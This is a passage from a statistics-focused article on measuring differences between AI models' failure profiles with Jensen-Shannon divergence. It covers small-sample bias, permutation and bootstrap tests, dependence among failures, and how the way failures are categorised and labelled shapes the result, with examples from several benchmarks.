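The approximation is poor when categories contain only a few failures. With one failure per model and eight categories, it gives 2.5 bits, which is more than the maximum. With 13 failures per model, the exact average is about 0.25 bits if all eight categories are equally common, but about 0.15 bits if one category has 79% of the failures and the other seven have 3% each. *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017) gives a similar approximation for significance and limits it to samples of about 100 or more.

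Models rarely have the same number of failures. With n₁ and n₂ failures, the noise floor is about (K − 1)/8 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) nats, so the smaller sample largely determines it. If one model has 13 failures, increasing the other's count from 13 to 878 lowers the floor only from 0.19 bits to about 0.10. Shade and Altmann (2023), in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, give a formula that agrees with this one for equal samples but not for unequal ones. In theirs, lengthening one text starts to raise the bias once it is more than about 2.4 times as long as the other. The formulas seem to differ because theirs treats the average profile as a pool in which the longer text counts for more, whereas here each model contributes half.

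### Accurate models leave few failures to compare

Only failures count towards n, so the best models are the hardest to compare. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, asked nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions in a strict data format. A program checked each answer and returned any errors to the model, which could try again up to three times. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, and 878 of those failures came from a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5. These are four of the nine:

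| Model | Attempts | Failures | Share of its most common failure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 878 | 72.9% | 70.4–75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 40 | 72.5% | 58.8–87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 13 | 76.9% | 53.8–100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 9 | 88.9% | 62.5–100% |

In 10 of its 13 failures, Opus wrote more text than the format allowed. The other three were identifiers in the wrong form. From these data, the true share of failures caused by overlong text could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

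Dividing the failures by type of question makes this worse. Opus had 11 failures on questions about company finances, 10 of them for length. It had two on general-knowledge questions, both for identifiers. The JSD between the two profiles is 0.77 bits, but it would have been 0.16 bits if one of the two general-knowledge failures had been for length. Verma declines to interpret the profile based on two failures.

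Small samples also produce the largest gaps between groups. Verma looked for the largest gap between any two groups in the share of failures that fell into a single category. Among groups with at least 20 failures, it was 72.9 percentage points. Without that minimum, it rose to 97.5 points, because two groups, one with four failures and one with five, each had failures in only one category.

The same chi-square approximation shows how many failures a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level over three categories, it needs about:

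| True profiles | JSD in bits | Failures per model | Runs per model at a 5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 and 20/30/50 | 0.096 | 37 | 740 |
| 40/30/30 and 30/30/40 | 0.010 | 340 | 6,800 |

Shrinking the gap to a third of its size requires about nine times as many failures. Treating success as a category makes every run count towards n, but the test then mostly detects a difference in failure rates.

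### Reshuffling the model labels

A permutation test avoids the chi-square approximation by measuring what chance does with the actual failures:

1. Calculate the JSD between the two models' profiles.
2. Pool all the failures, keeping their categories but removing the models' names.
3. Deal the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate the JSD between them.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 10,000.
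5. The p-value is the share of deals, counting the real one, whose JSD is at least as large as the original.

In Verma's counts, for example, Opus had 3 identifier failures and 10 length failures, while GPT-5.6 Luna had 8 and 3, which gives a JSD of 0.186 bits. There are 2,496,144 ways to split these 24 failures into groups of 13 and 11, few enough to check them all rather than sample. The JSD is at least 0.186 bits in 3.8% of them, so the difference just passes the usual 5% test if the failures are independent.

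The test also removes the need to choose K, the number of categories. Verma's classifier has eleven categories, but the failures of Opus and Luna fell into only two. The formula gives a noise floor of 0.30 bits for K = 11 and 0.03 bits for K = 2, so the observed 0.186 bits looks like noise with the first value and a clear difference with the second. Reshuffling uses only the categories that occur in the pool, so empty categories don't affect the result.

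No test can make up for very small samples. If two models have three failures each, and all of one model's failures are of one kind and all of the other's are of a second kind, the p-value is still 0.10, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide the six failures equally between the models separate the two kinds completely. With four failures each, the p-value is 0.03.

### Bootstrap intervals and bias correction

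A permutation test shows whether chance could explain a divergence, but not how large the true divergence might be. Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate that. They draw a new sample of the same size from each model's failures, putting each failure back after drawing it, and calculate the JSD between the new samples. They repeat this thousands of times and use the middle 95% of the values as an interval for the true divergence.

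For JSD, this simple version adds to the bias. It resamples from the observed profiles as if they were the true ones, but those profiles already differ by chance, and resampling adds a second round of chance differences. Two identical models with 44 failures each and eight categories will show a JSD of 0.057 bits on average, and their resampled values will average about 0.115 bits. Resampled values are also never negative, so an interval entirely above zero is not evidence of a difference.

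DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, use the second round of error to estimate the first:

corrected JSD = 2 × observed JSD − average resampled JSD

In the example, the corrected value is 2 × 0.057 − 0.115, or about 0. The correction assumes that resampling adds the same amount of bias as the original sampling did. It can produce values slightly below zero, as DeDeo and colleagues show for mutual information, and these are not calculation errors. A corrected value near zero means that the data show no difference beyond chance.

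DeDeo and colleagues recommend the method when there are at least as many observations as categories, and say it is particularly unsuited to samples with only one category. For example, resampling Opus's two identifier failures always gives two identifier failures, so Opus's profile would appear to have no uncertainty.

Random error remains after the bias is corrected. DeDeo and colleagues tested the bootstrap on mutual information in a table with 16 cells, the same number as in a comparison of two models across eight categories. The true mutual information averaged 0.55 bits. The typical error after correction was 0.28 bits with 16 observations and 0.05 bits with 256.

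A simpler correction subtracts the noise floor, (K − 1)/4n nats, from the observed JSD. This works best with a short, fixed list of categories. Gerlach and colleagues found that when larger samples keep turning up rare new categories, as happens with words, the bias shrinks more slowly than 1/n, and that this was true of all four entropy estimators they tried. Researchers who add failure categories as they read the data may have the same problem.

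Ranking pairs of models by how much they differ requires some correction. Without it, accurate models will tend to look the most distinctive just because they have the fewest failures.

### Several failures from one task

The methods so far treat failures as independent, but often they are not. A model that misunderstands a task may fail it in the same way on every run. Suppose two identical models each fail 25 tasks, and each failed task produces four failures of the same kind. Each model then has 100 failures, but only 25 are independent. With eight categories, the average JSD between the models is about 0.10 bits, while the significance threshold for 100 independent failures is 0.051 bits. A test that ignored the repetition would report a significant difference more than 80% of the time.

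The observations in Verma's data depend on each other in several ways. Retries follow failures, some questions appear in more than one run, and a model reaches later steps only if it passes earlier ones. Haiku's 878 failures come from just 68 questions. Verma therefore resampled whole questions, keeping all the runs and attempts for each one. The intervals in the table above come from this method.

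Resampling by question usually widens an interval. GPT-4o mini's most common failure made up 66.7% of its 33 failures. Resampling by question gave an interval of 45.7% to 83.3%, while a standard calculation that treats the failures as independent gave about 51% to 83%. For Haiku, however, resampling by question gave a slightly narrower interval than the standard calculation, probably because the model made the same formatting error in all 475 of its first attempts, so its failures varied little from question to question.

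A permutation test can also keep repeated failures on the same task together. If both models attempted the same tasks, the researcher tosses a coin for each task and swaps the two models' complete results on it if the coin lands heads. This also gives both groups equally hard tasks. The procedure tests whether the models are interchangeable in every respect, including how often they fail, so it is safest when their failure rates are similar.

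Rerunning the same benchmark adds less information than you would expect from the number of new failures. You can learn much more about a model from a hundred failures on a hundred tasks than from a hundred failures on ten tasks.

### Comparing many models

Nine models make 36 pairs, so the Holm-Bonferroni correction that Jensen and colleagues used in the nuclear benchmark would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. The difference between Opus and Luna, with a p-value of 0.038, would not pass if it were one of 36 comparisons.

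The correction also raises the minimum amount of data. Even if two models each fail in only one way, and the two ways are different, they now need at least seven failures each. With 500 reshuffles, no pair could pass, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

A researcher who tests only the pair with the largest divergence still has to correct for all 36 pairs, because they had to look at all of them to find it.

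### Adding small constants to empty categories

Researchers sometimes keep KL divergence finite by adding a small amount to every count so that no category is empty. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2016) replaces an observed share of zero with 1/n. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) adds a constant c to every count in the second distribution, which turns a share of Nᵢ/n into (Nᵢ + c)/(n + Kc).

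JSD stays bounded without added constants, as Corander, Remes and colleagues note in *Non-parametric Likelihood-free Inference with Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2022). Adding them can change the result a great deal, and the size of the change depends on how many unused categories the researcher happened to include. For two models with one failure each, in different categories, adding 0.5 to each of eight categories reduces the JSD from 1 bit to 0.08. With only three categories, it falls to 0.15.

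Adding a constant to each category's count can also create a difference between models. Suppose one model has 10 failures and another has 1,000, and both sets split 90/10 between the same two categories. Their JSD is 0. Adding 0.5 to each of the eight categories raises it to 0.11 bits, because the constants make up 4 of the first model's 14 adjusted failures but only 4 of the second model's 1,004.

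### Detectable differences can be trivial

With enough failures, almost any two models will show a statistically significant difference. At 10,000 failures per model and eight categories, the 5% threshold is about 0.0005 bits. Two models whose failures split 50/50 and 53/47 have a JSD of about 0.00065 bits, which is above the threshold. Yet someone guessing which of the two produced a given failure would be right only 51.5% of the time.

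In the recommendation study by Jack and colleagues, the JSD between the two companies' failure profiles was only 0.0015 bits. But with 7,763 failures for each company, G is about 32 with two degrees of freedom. If the failures were independent, chance would produce a value that large less than once in a million comparisons. The profiles do differ, but hardly any decision would depend on the difference.

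Researchers can avoid this confusion by deciding beforehand how large a divergence must be to matter, then reporting the corrected JSD and its interval alongside the p-value. Reporting the total variation distance also helps, because readers can understand it as a share of failures.

Small samples create the opposite risk of mistaking a lack of evidence for similarity. In Verma's data, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol have a JSD of 0.031 bits, slightly below the noise floor of 0.036 for their 11 and 9 failures. They may well fail in the same way, but with so few failures, a test would miss a true divergence of 0.1 bits, about the same as that between A and B, more than half the time.

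## How the choice of categories changes the divergence

Collecting more failures reduces the noise in a JSD, but the value still depends on how researchers sort the failures. The same two models can have a JSD of 0 under one list of categories and 1 bit under another.

### Merging and splitting categories

Suppose one model's failures divide 40/10/25/25 among four categories, and another's divide 10/40/25/25. The JSD between these two profiles is 0.139 bits. If the first two categories are "called the wrong tool" and "called the right tool with the wrong settings", a researcher might reasonably merge them into "tool error". Both profiles become 50/25/25, and the JSD falls to 0.

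Merging categories can only lower JSD or leave it unchanged. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. JSD measures how much information a failure's category gives about which model produced it. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) describes this as how separable the two distributions are. Anyone who knows the detailed category can work out the broad one, so the broad one cannot give more information about the model. For the same reason, splitting a category can only raise JSD or leave it unchanged.

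The chain rule, which earlier separated failure rates from failure composition, also gives the exact loss from merging:

JSD(detailed categories) = JSD(groups) + Σ m_g JSD_g

Here m_g is the average of the two models' shares in group g. JSD_g measures how differently their failures split within that group, with each model weighted by its share of the group. Merging removes the last term. In the example, tool errors make up half of each model's failures, so m_g is 0.5. They split 80/20 for one model and 20/80 for the other, which gives a JSD of 0.278 bits. Merging removed half of that, or 0.139 bits.

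Merging categories leaves the JSD unchanged when both models' failures are split among those categories in the same proportions. Merging the last two categories of the example therefore keeps the JSD at 0.139 bits, while merging either tool category with one of the last two lowers it to 0.102 bits.

The JSD between any two models is 0 if all their failures go in a single category. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit if every individual failure gets its own category, even for a model and its exact copy, because no category then contains failures from both.

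The choice of categories can also change which models look most alike. Suppose a second pair of models has profiles of 30/30/20/20 and 20/20/30/30. Their JSD is 0.029 bits whether or not the first two categories are merged. The first pair's JSD is almost five times as large with four categories, but it falls below the second pair's after merging.

Published results show effects of this size. *UniACE* has six failure categories in two groups. The decision-level group contains unparseable output, invalid tool calls and faulty reasoning, and the execution-level group contains running out of steps, context or time. GPT-5-mini's labels are 49.2% faulty reasoning, 32.4% running out of steps and 12.9% invalid tool calls. DeepSeek-V3.2's are 37.8% unparseable output, 31.8% faulty reasoning and 24.5% running out of steps. These shares imply that the JSD between the two models is at least 0.12 bits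 over the six categories but at most 0.015 bits over the two groups. Most of the difference comes from unparseable output, which makes up at most 5.5% of GPT-5-mini's labels and is merged with other failures in the decision-level group.

Researchers often merge error categories before publishing. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) used a language model to look for 31 detailed types of error in 4,032 runs on office software, then merged the types into six categories for reporting. If merging adds the counts together, the JSD over the six categories cannot be higher than the JSD over all 31.

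### Sorting by symptom or by cause

Two equally detailed sets of categories can give very different divergences if one describes what was wrong with the answer and the other describes how the agent came to give it. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) classifies the same failures in both ways.

They compared two designs for agents that answer questions about a body of code. In semantic search, one agent retrieves passages from an index built in advance. In deep agentic search, a planner sends a second agent to explore the files, and that agent returns a short summary. The same four language models ran in both designs. Semantic search answered 65.2% of the questions correctly, and deep agentic search 46.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then coded all 1,621 failures twice, once by cause and once by symptom:

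| Coding | Category | Semantic search | Deep agentic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Breakdown between planner and second agent | 0 | 414 |
| Cause | Never found the right code | 338 | 242 |
| Cause | Answered after little or no reading | 114 | 59 |
| Cause | Misread the right code | 108 | 53 |
| Cause | Endless loop | 18 | 134 |
| Cause | Tools returned errors | 53 | 88 |
| Symptom | Described the wrong code | 304 | 419 |
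| Symptom | No answer | 80 | 240 |
| Symptom | Wrong statement about the right code | 96 | 149 |
| Symptom | Denied that the code exists | 94 | 84 |
| Symptom | Incomplete answer | 57 | 98 |

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues measured the difference with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association between design and category) to 1 (the strongest possible association). V was 0.56 when failures were grouped by cause and 0.16 when they were grouped by symptom. The JSD calculated from the counts is 0.323 bits by cause and 0.021 bits by symptom, about a fifteenth as much.

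Much of the difference by cause follows from how the categories are defined, because an agent that works alone cannot have a breakdown between planner and second agent. The distinction between these breakdowns and all other failures accounts for 0.25 of the 0.323 bits. Without the 414 breakdowns, Cramér's V is 0.35 and the JSD is 0.095 bits, still more than four times the JSD by symptom.

The data-processing inequality helps to explain this result. It also applies to random relabelling, as long as the probabilities are the same for both models. If each cause led to each symptom at the same rate in both designs, the JSD by symptom could not exceed the JSD by cause. The published rates allow a check of this condition for one symptom, a missing answer. Across both designs, 98.7% of endless loops ended without an answer, compared with 9.4% of breakdowns and 6.0% of failures to find the code.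 Applying these pooled rates to each design's mix of causes predicts about 76 missing answers for semantic search and 243 for deep agentic search. The actual counts were 80 and 240.

A low JSD over symptoms is poor evidence that two systems fail for the same reasons. A high JSD is stronger evidence that the reasons differ, because if causes lead to symptoms in the same way in both systems, the JSD over causes must be at least as large. But two models can respond differently to the same cause. When a tool is broken, for example, one model might report it while the other invents an answer.

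Many failure profiles mostly record symptoms, because these are easier to identify than causes and require less judgement. *EngiWorld*'s main categories, such as declaring a task complete and reaching the turn limit, describe how a run ended. In the repository study, two researchers independently coded 400 failures, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for symptoms and 0.78 for causes. The language model's kappa with their agreed labels was 0.82.

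These scores are good, but they do not rule out bias in the coding. The records included the sequence of tools the agent used, which would usually show which design produced the failure. A coder who expects planners and their helpers to misunderstand each other could blame the hand-off too readily, and the human coders could share that expectation.

### Failures that fit several categories

When a failed run involves several errors, a researcher can pick one label, count every label, or treat each combination of labels as its own category.

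Giving each failure only one label when several apply can make the result depend on an arbitrary rule. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tested 12 models on mathematics problems in 11 languages and had Claude Sonnet 5 look for evidence of several kinds of failure in each answer. In "compositional collapse", a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are right and a later one introduces an error that spreads. Of 1,546 failures, 775 had evidence for more than one category, and in 761 of these the categories were collapse and drift only.

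The classifier checked the categories in a fixed order and kept the first match. Collapse was the most common failure in all 12 models when the classifier checked for it first, but drift was the most common in 11 of them when drift came first. Across the six orders that could affect the result, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

The order affects JSD too. If every overlap counts as collapse with drift, the published figures give these numbers of failures for two of the models:

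| Model | Collapse only | Drift only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 14 | 18 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 24 | 24 | 7 |

The JSD is 0.021 bits if the overlaps are counted as collapse and 0.063 bits if they are counted as drift. For samples of this size and three categories, the 5% significance threshold is about 0.036 bits if the failures are independent, so whether the models appear to differ depends on which category is checked first. Keeping "both" as a separate category gives 0.065 bits. Merging categories can't increase the JSD, by the data-processing inequality, so this value must be at least as large as the other two.

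Giving each combination of labels its own category works well when there are only a few labels. With 14 labels there are more than 16,000 possible combinations, and most would contain no failures or only one.

*UniACE* counts every label instead, so a failed run with three labels counts three times as much as a run with one. A language model assigns the labels after reading the run's full record, the error message, and the reasons for the failing score.

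Shares of labels also don't show how many types of failure occurred in each run. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) used MAST, a fixed list of 14 failure types, to label 310 runs in which agents diagnosed faults in computer systems. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 2.6 types per failed run, Kimi-K2 4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B 5.3. If a type occurred in half of the failed runs of both Gemini and GPT-OSS, it would make up 19% of Gemini's labels but 9% of GPT-OSS's.

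This can also shrink real differences. GPT-OSS planned one action and took another in 94% of runs, about three times Gemini's rate of 31%. If those rates also hold for failed runs, this failure makes up about 18% of GPT-OSS's labels and 12% of Gemini's, a ratio of only 1.5. A better summary would report both the JSD and the share of failed runs with each label.

Some labels may not describe why a run failed. Sebin and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs. Repetition is often sensible when an agent is checking whether a system has recovered, so counting it in the failed runs would make normal behavior look like a cause of failure.

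Merging categories can raise the JSD when a failure can have more than one label. Suppose model X has 50 failures labelled both "wrong tool" and "wrong settings", and 50 labelled only "stopped early". Model Y has 50 failures with each label alone. Each label has a share of one third in both models, so the JSD is 0. If the two tool labels are merged and the merged label is counted once per failure, model X's profile becomes 50/50 and model Y's becomes 67/33, which raises the JSD to 0.021 bits. The rule that merging never raises JSD applies only when the merged count is the sum of the old counts, and here model X's merged count is 50 instead of 100.

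### Errors in the labels

Labelling errors can lower or raise JSD, depending on whether the labeller makes the same errors for both models. Take the example models A and B, whose failures divide 50/30/20 and 20/30/50 and whose JSD is 0.096 bits. Suppose a labeller chooses the right category 80% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. A category with a true share of p then gets a share of

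0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

The profiles become 45/31/24 and 24/31/45. The gaps between them shrink to 70% of their true size, and JSD falls to 0.047 bits, about half the true value. Random errors can never increase the true divergence if they relabel failures with the same probabilities for both models.

Researchers can correct for such errors if they know the error rates, which they can estimate by labelling some failures by hand. For example, subtracting 10 percentage points from A's 45% share and dividing by 0.7 gives the original 50%. However, the correction also magnifies sampling noise.

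Labelling errors that differ between models can create a divergence where none exists. Suppose two models both have the true profile 50/30/20, but one writes long explanations that lead the labeller to mistake 40% of its wrong tool calls for wrong answers. Its labelled profile becomes 30/30/40, and the measured JSD between the models is 0.043 bits instead of 0. Collecting more failures would make this false difference more statistically significant.

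A good overall agreement score does not show what kind of errors the labeller makes. If labels were 90% correct for one model and 70% for another, the overall score would still look respectable. Researchers therefore need to check a sample from each model to see which categories the labeller confuses, as well as how often it is wrong.

The labels themselves also need checking. *UniACE* reports a kappa of 0.95 between its language model judge and people, but this measures agreement on whether runs succeeded, not on why they failed. Agreement on these two judgements differed greatly in Beesetty's study, where native speakers of the 11 languages reviewed 179 answers. Their kappa with Sonnet 5 was 0.932 on whether the answer was right, but only 0.093 on whether a wrong answer showed collapse.

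The category could still be meaningful. A second set of native speakers labelled the same failures and agreed with the first set much better than Sonnet 5 had, with a kappa of 0.659. Sonnet 5 had received a different definition, example and question than the people had. When Beesetty gave it the human instructions word for word, its kappa with the second set rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The original labels were unreliable mainly because of the instructions, so a stronger model with the same instructions might not have helped.

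Sonnet 5 found collapse 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did, partly because of errors in the test. In one set of problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out a necessary condition, so the models solved a different problem from the one in the answer key. Sonnet 5 often labelled the resulting mismatch as collapse. Outside that set, the ratio was 1.17.

Sonnet 5, which labelled the failures, was also one of the 12 models in the study, and its own failures were the least ambiguous. Of these, 10.9% fit more than one category, compared with 72.3% for Neural-Chat-7b. Sonnet 5 may have labelled its own failures differently, but weaker models generally had more overlap between categories, so the gap could equally reflect messier answers. Having a second, unrelated model label the same failures would help separate these explanations.

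### When some categories are closer than others

JSD does not depend on how similar the categories are or what order they are listed in. Moving 10% of failures from "wrong tool" to "wrong settings" has the same effect as moving them to "deleted the user's files", if the shares are otherwise the same.

This matters most when the categories have an order. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models judge the urgency of medical problems. The four possible answers were to stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For 217 cases on which doctors disagreed, it compared five answers from each model with the judgements of five doctors.

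They used JSD and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's shares must move to turn it into the other. For ordered categories one step apart, it is

W(P, Q) = Σ |P(up to k) − Q(up to k)|

where P(up to k) is the total share of the first k categories, and the sum runs over every category except the last. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a JSD of 0.252, close to the lowest of the 12 models, which ranged from 0.245 to 0.327. But its Wasserstein distance, 0.957, was the highest, in a range that started at 0.816.

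A model that moves a few answers a long way can have a low JSD but a high Wasserstein distance. Suppose doctors' judgements split 40/30/20/10, from least to most urgent. One model gives 20/30/20/30, moving 20% of answers from "stay at home" to "emergency department". Its JSD is 0.06 bits and its Wasserstein distance is 0.6. Another gives 0/70/20/10, moving 40% of answers by one step. Its JSD is much higher, at 0.26 bits, but its Wasserstein distance is lower, at 0.4.

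The 12 models differ only slightly on either measure, and five answers per case leave a lot of noise, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the principle that the choice of categories changes the divergence. Linzmayer and colleagues treat the measures as complementary. Neither shows whether a model overestimates or underestimates urgency, which can matter more to a patient than the size of the difference.

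Most failure categories have no natural order, but many belong to groups, and groups can supply distances. Suppose two categories in the same group are one step apart and two categories in different groups are two steps apart. The Wasserstein distance then has a simple form:

W = TV(detailed categories) + TV(groups)

For the models with profiles 40/10/25/25 and 10/40/25/25, total variation is 0.3 over the four categories and 0 after merging the first two, so W is 0.3. If the same 30% of failures moved to a category in another group, W would be 0.6, while the JSD over the four categories would still be 0.139 bits. The Wasserstein distance replaces one judgement with another, because researchers have to decide how far apart the categories are, but it requires them to state that judgement openly.

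### Categories taken from the data or fixed in advance

Researchers can write the list of categories before they look at the failures, or derive it from the failures. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai et al., 2026) automates the second approach. For each wrong answer, a language model is given the question, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It identifies the first major error and writes a short, free-form label for it. A language model then groups these labels into categories, revises the categories as it processes more labels, and assigns every error to one of them. The same process can then divide each category into subcategories.

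They applied this to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and got 17 main categories. The most common, at 15.6% of failures, was leaving out something the task required, which they say researchers have largely neglected. The main advantage of taking categories from the data is that they can include failures that nobody would have thought to list in advance.

The disadvantage is that a second run can produce a different list. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues repeated the process with reworded instructions and a larger sample, and about 88% of the categories matched. With a smaller model and half the original sample, every new category matched an old one, but together they covered only 52% of the old list.

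Even when categories match across runs, splitting one into several can affect JSD. The most common category corresponded to three in the larger rerun: missing content, policy violations, and the wrong tone or style. If the assignments otherwise stay the same, such a split can only raise the JSD between two models or leave it unchanged.

Individual labels also varied when the researchers reworded the instructions for the first step. In 25 of the 100 pairs of labels they examined by hand, the two labels described different errors. Another language model chose the assigned category over a random one about 92% of the time. This test is easy because a random category will often be obviously wrong, so the result does not show that the assigned category was the best of the 17.

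Studies are also hard to compare when each uses its own list of categories. A JSD of 0.1 bits over five categories may describe a very different gap from 0.1 bits over 50. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) compared the language mistakes in real and artificial student essays, using one set of error types for one collection of essays and a different set for the other two. The JSD between real and artificial essays is meaningful within each collection. But a lower JSD in one collection does not show that its artificial essays are more realistic, since its error types may be broader.

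The main argument for fixed categories is that they let researchers compare models over time and repeat studies. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues themselves accept this argument and offer their 17 categories as a fixed list for these purposes. Applying the list also takes less work than creating a new one. A fixed list prevents researchers from adjusting the categories, even unintentionally, until the models look as different or as similar as the researchers expected.

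But fixed categories can be too broad to be useful. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, grouped 1,244 agent failures by cause and found that a broad outcome such as incomplete work covered quite different errors, including planning without acting and stopping before delivering a file. A fixed list also becomes outdated if new models fail in ways it doesn't cover. Those failures end up under "other", where different failures count as the same. Updating the list solves this, but researchers must then relabel the old failures before they can compare old and new results.

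The right level of detail depends partly on the purpose. Wu and colleagues tried three levels in a system that uses small models' mistakes to find relevant advice for larger ones, and the middle level worked best. Broad categories lost information about the failure, and very narrow ones left too few examples to choose from. Comparing models involves a similar trade-off, because narrow categories preserve real differences but add noise.

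If their categories are nested, researchers can fix the main categories in advance, take subcategories from the data, and report the JSD at both levels. The chain rule divides the detailed JSD into a part between the main categories and a part within them. Other studies that use the same main categories, labelling rules and tasks can compare the first part directly. The second part shows how much of the difference between the models the main categories hide. For GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 in *UniACE*, at most 0.015 bits lie between the two main categories and more than 0.1 bits lie within them, so reporting only the first part would miss most of the difference. Each level needs its own correction for noise, because the more detailed one has more categories and fewer failures in each.

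## What evidence would show a shared or opposed mechanism

Even with thousands of failures for each model and full agreement on the labels, the JSD between the two profiles wouldn't show whether the models fail by the same mechanism. A category's share depends on which tasks a model fails, which mechanisms are at work on those tasks, and what each mechanism produces there, and a profile shows only the combined result.

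### One profile, many possible mechanisms

Let w(t) be the share of a model's failures that come from tasks of type t. Let r(m|t) be the share of those failures that mechanism m produces, and c(i|m,t) the probability that such a failure falls into category i. Then

pᵢ = Σₜ Σₘ w(t) r(m|t) c(i|m,t)

and a profile gives only the left-hand side.

Different mechanisms can produce the same failure profile. For example, models D and E might fail at one type of task in two ways, wrong tool calls and early stops. Half of D's failures come from misreading tool descriptions, which leads to wrong tool calls 80% of the time and early stops 20% of the time. The other half come from losing track of the instructions, which leads to wrong tool calls 20% of the time and early stops 80% of the time. The share of D's failures that are wrong tool calls is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. All of E's failures come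 from a third mechanism, guessing when the right step is unclear, which splits 50/50 between the two categories. The JSD between D and E is 0, though they share no mechanism.

One mechanism can also produce two different failure profiles. Suppose models D and E both fail only by losing track of the instructions. This leads to a wrong tool call in 90% of failures on database tasks and 10% of failures on web tasks, and to an early stop in the rest. If 80% of D's failures are on database tasks and 80% of E's are on web tasks, D's share of wrong tool calls is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and E's is 0.26. The JSD between their profiles is 0.17 bits, almost twice the value for the example models A and B.

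Collecting more failures would not solve this, because a profile contains too few numbers. A profile with five categories has only four independent shares, but even one type of task with three possible mechanisms has 14 unknowns: two for the mix of mechanisms, and four for each mechanism's own mix of categories. A real divergence proves that at least one of w, r and c differs between the models, but not which.

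### Weaker agents have different profiles

Even on a single benchmark, w(t) differs between models, because harder tasks make up a larger share of a stronger model's failures. The tasks in *WorldBench* have reference solutions of two to five steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 39% of the two-step tasks and 65% of the five-step tasks. EuroLLM-9B failed 85% of the two-step tasks and 95% of the five-step tasks, so easy tasks make up a larger share of its failures than of Gemini's.

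The way runs ended also followed ability closely in the results of Ranaldi and colleagues:

| Agent | Success | Runs that reached the step limit | Malformed actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.2% | 10% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 48.8% | 17% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.0% | 19% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 17% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.6% | 25% | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.1% | 34% | 2.60 |
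| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.5% | 52% | 4.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.6% | 55% | 4.80 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 10.8% | 58% | 5.10 |

The rank correlation between success and reaching the limit is −0.97. Qwen3-4B looks much more like EuroLLM-9B, which is from a different developer, than like Qwen3-32B, a larger model from its own family.

This also affects the composition of failures. The step limit accounts for 43% of EuroLLM's failures but at most 20% of Gemini's, since Gemini reached it in 10% of runs and failed in 50.8%. This difference alone makes the JSD between the two models at least about 0.05 bits. Weak models may get stuck more often, and getting stuck may be a mechanism, but then the divergence adds little to what we can already infer from the success rates.

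Comparing models of equal ability avoids much of this problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-32B succeeded almost equally often, yet Qwen reached the limit about twice as often. Their success rates can't explain that difference, so it is a better place to start looking for a mechanism than the much larger gap between Gemini and EuroLLM.

### A large divergence does not mean "opposite"

JSD measures how far apart two distributions are but not in which direction, so a large value does not show opposed mechanisms, although Shehata and Li read it that way. The maximum of 1 bit means only that two models have no failure category in common. For example, three models that each fail in a single, different way are all 1 bit apart, but they cannot all be opposites of one another.

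Two mechanisms are opposed only if some change pushes the models in opposite directions. If longer instructions made one model stop earlier and another continue longer, we could reasonably call their responses opposed. Profiles collected under one set of conditions can't show this, because the conditions never change.

### The best case for a shared cause

A small divergence can be more informative, provided there is something to compare it with. Wu and colleagues had small models answer about 15,000 mathematics questions. GPT-4o-mini labelled the mistakes and wrote a short critique of each wrong answer. The researchers then pooled the mistakes of three small models from one family and compared the resulting profile with that of a large model:

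| Small models | Large model | Rank correlation | Shared among the ten most common failures | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Llama | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 9 | 0.047 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.46 | 4 | 0.132 |
| Qwen | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.43 | 4 | 0.146 |

The last two rows are the control. Hard questions and GPT-4o-mini's labelling habits would tend to make all four pairs similar, so they can't easily explain why profiles match so much better within a family. The difference in ability should also have made the small and large models' profiles less similar. With only two families, though, it is hard to know how general the pattern is.

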